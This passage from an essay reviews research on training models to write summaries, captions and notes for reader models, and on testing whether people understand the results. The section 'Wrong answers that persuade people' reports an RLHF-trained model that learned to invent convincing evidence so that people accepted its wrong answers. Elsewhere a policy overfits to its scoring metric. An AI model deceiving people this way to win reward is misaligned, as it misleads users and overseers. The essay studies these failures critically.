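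Neither comparison tested whether training tunes a writer to its reader. *Learning What to Remember* (2026) comes closer. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write notes for a frozen Qwen3-14B reader. The notes helped six readers from four model families, and the paper concludes that the writer isn't specialized to one reader. But it compared having the notes with having none, and almost any relevant notes should help, including ones that suit the original reader best. A stronger test would give each reader notes that the model wrote before and after training.

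*MemLife* (2026) provides better evidence that training the reader is risky. Researchers trained the model that writes memories of long first-person videos (the writer), the model that answers from those memories (the reader), or both. Training the reader improved its results on the benchmark used for training but not on a new one. Training only the writer improved accuracy on the new benchmark with the same untrained reader. This supports the common choice to keep the reader frozen, though the study tested new videos and questions, not a new reader.

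A policy can adapt closely to its scoring system. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), a model learned to rewrite search queries so that the right document would appear in the top ten results. When the researchers used the same search engine but counted only the top three results, the model's queries did worse than those of the untrained model, so a small change in scoring reversed the benefit of training. Adding a score for query quality to the reward kept the trained models above the untrained one.

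A reward based on a reader's confidence can be especially narrow. *High Fidelity Textual User Representation over Heterogeneous Sources via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained summaries of users by rewarding the probability a model gave to the correct prediction. The summaries came to focus on the users' activities and left out most of the information from other sources, which had little effect on that probability. Another reader, or a person with a different purpose, might have needed the omitted information.

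The caption experiments don't settle whether training tunes captions to a particular reader. CapRL's captions helped models unrelated to its reader, while LineupRL's quiz-trained captions did worse on the identification test with both the original reader and new ones. Researchers could measure tuning directly by training two policies on the same quiz with different readers, then having both readers score both sets of texts.

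### What people understand

Researchers sometimes use a model's answers as a stand-in for human understanding. *Does This Summary Answer My Question?* (Spinoso-Di Piano and Cheung, 2024) describes a system that writes ten summaries in response to a question, then ranks them partly by how likely Llama 3 is to reproduce the answer from each one. The selected summaries were closer to human-written references. But Llama 3 had also produced the target answer from the full document, and the evaluation measured similarity to references, so the result doesn't show that people understood the selected summaries better.

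*LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized study of 4,563 people. Each participant read original texts, simplified versions or both, in a field such as medicine, law or finance. Each text was followed by two multiple-choice questions with five options each. The people who wrote the questions hadn't seen the simplified versions, so they couldn't write questions that favored those versions.

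Accuracy rose from 44.3 percent with the original texts to 48.2 percent with the simplified ones. Corrected for guessing, it rose from about 30 to 35 percent. The gain was much larger for biomedical articles, at 14.6 points. The study used only 31 texts, so the overall average depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

Only some participants could look at the text while answering. Not having it lowered accuracy by up to about nine points, but the benefit of simplification remained about four points. Simplification therefore did more than make answers easier to look up. In an earlier pilot study with longer texts, people began searching for answers instead of trying to understand the passage, so the main study used short excerpts.

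To produce the simplified texts, one model repeatedly revised the simplifier's instructions, guided by other models' scores for readability and fidelity to the original rather than by a quiz reward. This resembles optimization against a judge, except that it changed the instructions and not the model. The result shows that texts tuned to automatic scores can help people, at least when readability is one of the scores.

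Asking people's opinions of a text is a poor substitute for testing their understanding of it. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) gave 50 people without medical training summaries of health research. Each person read three summaries written by experts, then three that a model had personalized after a conversation with that person, and answered questions testing recall and deeper understanding. Average comprehension scores rose from 9.03 with the expert summaries to 9.83 with the personalized ones, which people also rated higher on all nine measures of quality.

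Yet the ratings had almost no correlation with comprehension. A strong correlation is unlikely, but with only 50 people and many perfect scores, the study could have missed one of around 0.3. The comprehension gain is also hard to attribute to the writing, because people may have learned something from the conversation itself and the personalized summaries always came second.

An earlier study had a similar result. According to Chan and colleagues, *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* (Guo, Sohn and Leroy, 2025) found that people rated machine-written and human-written health summaries about equally but understood the human-written ones better. However, Neuroscience News reports an experiment by a researcher named Markowitz in which people understood scientific studies better from GPT-4's summaries than from human-written ones. The results may differ because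 of the quality of the human summaries, since specialists in plain language are harder to beat than scientists writing about their own work.

None of the 2025 and 2026 training runs discussed above included a test of how well people understood the trained model's texts, and no published study appears to have tested this for any model trained with a question-answering reward. The closest precedent is Arumae and Liu's 2019 fill-in-the-blank quiz for crowd workers, which had the same format as their training questions.

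Such a study would be feasible. Researchers could randomly assign people to read captions or summaries the model wrote before training, ones it wrote after training, or nothing, then ask them questions written by someone who had seen neither version. If the true difference were four points, as in the simplification study, detecting it reliably would take about 2,400 independent answers per group. With ten questions per person, that means at least 240 people per group, and probably more because one person's answers tend to be related. Limiting reading time would keep longer texts from scoring higher just because people spent longer on them.

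### Wrong answers that persuade people

A text can also mislead people while seeming more helpful. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained a model to choose between two answers to questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset and argue for its choice. The reward came from models trained on human judgments, so it was a judge reward derived from people's approval, not a quiz reward.

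Thirty-five people then had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 percent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 percent with another. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less, but its answers were hardly more accurate.

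*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later reexamination in ICLR Blogposts, weakens this result considerably. It reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 percent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the passages at all, so they could reward a plausible argument but couldn't check it.

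With full passages, a newer model and some other changes, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training. When the researchers kept the newer model but truncated the passages as in the original experiment, accuracy barely improved, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. Truncation therefore can't fully explain the original failure. The researchers didn't repeat the test with people, so it's unknown whether the corrected model's remaining errors would have been more persuasive.

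The original experiment is best read as a warning about rewards that have no access to the facts. A quiz reward has an answer key, but the key contains only the facts its questions cover. Human tests of texts from quiz-trained models should therefore include questions about details the texts get wrong, to see whether people notice the errors or believe them.

### What understanding would require

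Someone who understands a passage can usually draw conclusions it doesn't state, apply it to a new case and recognize when it doesn't contain the answer to a question. These abilities don't fully define understanding, but researchers can test each one. The table uses the paragraph about Pushkin, which explains that his support for social reform angered the government.

| Ability | Example question | A suitable test |
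|---|---|---|
| Recall | What did Pushkin publish in 1820? | An ordinary quiz |
| Inference | Would he probably have stayed in the capital if he had avoided politics? | Questions that combine several facts |
| Transfer | What might another reformist poet have expected from the same government? | New cases, with the text taken away |
| Recognizing gaps | What was his first poem about? | Questions the text can't answer |

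Inference questions are a weaker test of a summary when the reader is a strong model. If a summary lists the relevant facts without connecting them, a capable model may work out the connection itself, and the summary earns the same point as one that explains it. A weaker model or a person might need the explanation. Testing the same summaries with readers of different ability would show whether the explanation helps.

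Tests of transfer to new problems are harder to pass with isolated facts, which is why the one by Cetin and colleagues exposed the copied solutions. Forecasting a time series from its caption, as in LineupRL, also tests more than recall, although a forecast can succeed just because the caption gives the last value.

Designers can also build some transfer into the reward. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) trains a model to summarize what a student knows from the student's past answers. A second model reads the summary and predicts the student's other answers, which can include later ones. An accurate description, such as "adds fractions correctly but forgets to simplify", is more useful for this than a list of past answers. The method suits sources that keep producing new data, but is harder to apply to a single photograph.

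A reader can be good at using the information in a text but bad at noticing what is missing, so the two skills need separate scores. In the FEVER experiment, after sentence selection had deleted all the evidence for a claim, the reader answered "not enough info" 74.6 percent of the time. On the clinical-trial articles, it did so only 55.5 percent of the time. An ordinary quiz would have marked some of the reader's unjustified answers as correct.

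Asking a model whether it has enough information may not help much either. On MultiRC, Yao and colleagues simulated giving the reader the full paragraph again for the quarter of hidden questions it seemed least likely to have enough information to answer. This raised accuracy from 67 to 74 percent, but choosing the quarter at random raised it to 73. The check worked better on FEVER, where it raised accuracy from 71 to 86 percent, compared with 77 for a random quarter.

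For people, confidence ratings can serve the same purpose if researchers compare each rating with whether the answer was correct. In the simplification study, people became more accurate and more confident, but average confidence doesn't show whether the increase was mainly on correct answers, which would be a good sign. If people also became more confident in their wrong answers, the simpler text would have made it harder for them to know when to check the original.

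A writer can help by stating what the source leaves out, for example that an article on a new drug doesn't mention side effects. A coverage quiz normally gives no credit for that sentence, because its questions are about what the source contains. Designers could add questions that the source can't answer and reward the reader for saying so, but a reader that abstains whenever the summary lacks an answer would earn those points without the sentence. For the sentence to earn credit, the quiz would need to include a question about whether the article discusses side effects. Without the sentence, a reader with only the summary can't tell whether the article or the summary left them out.
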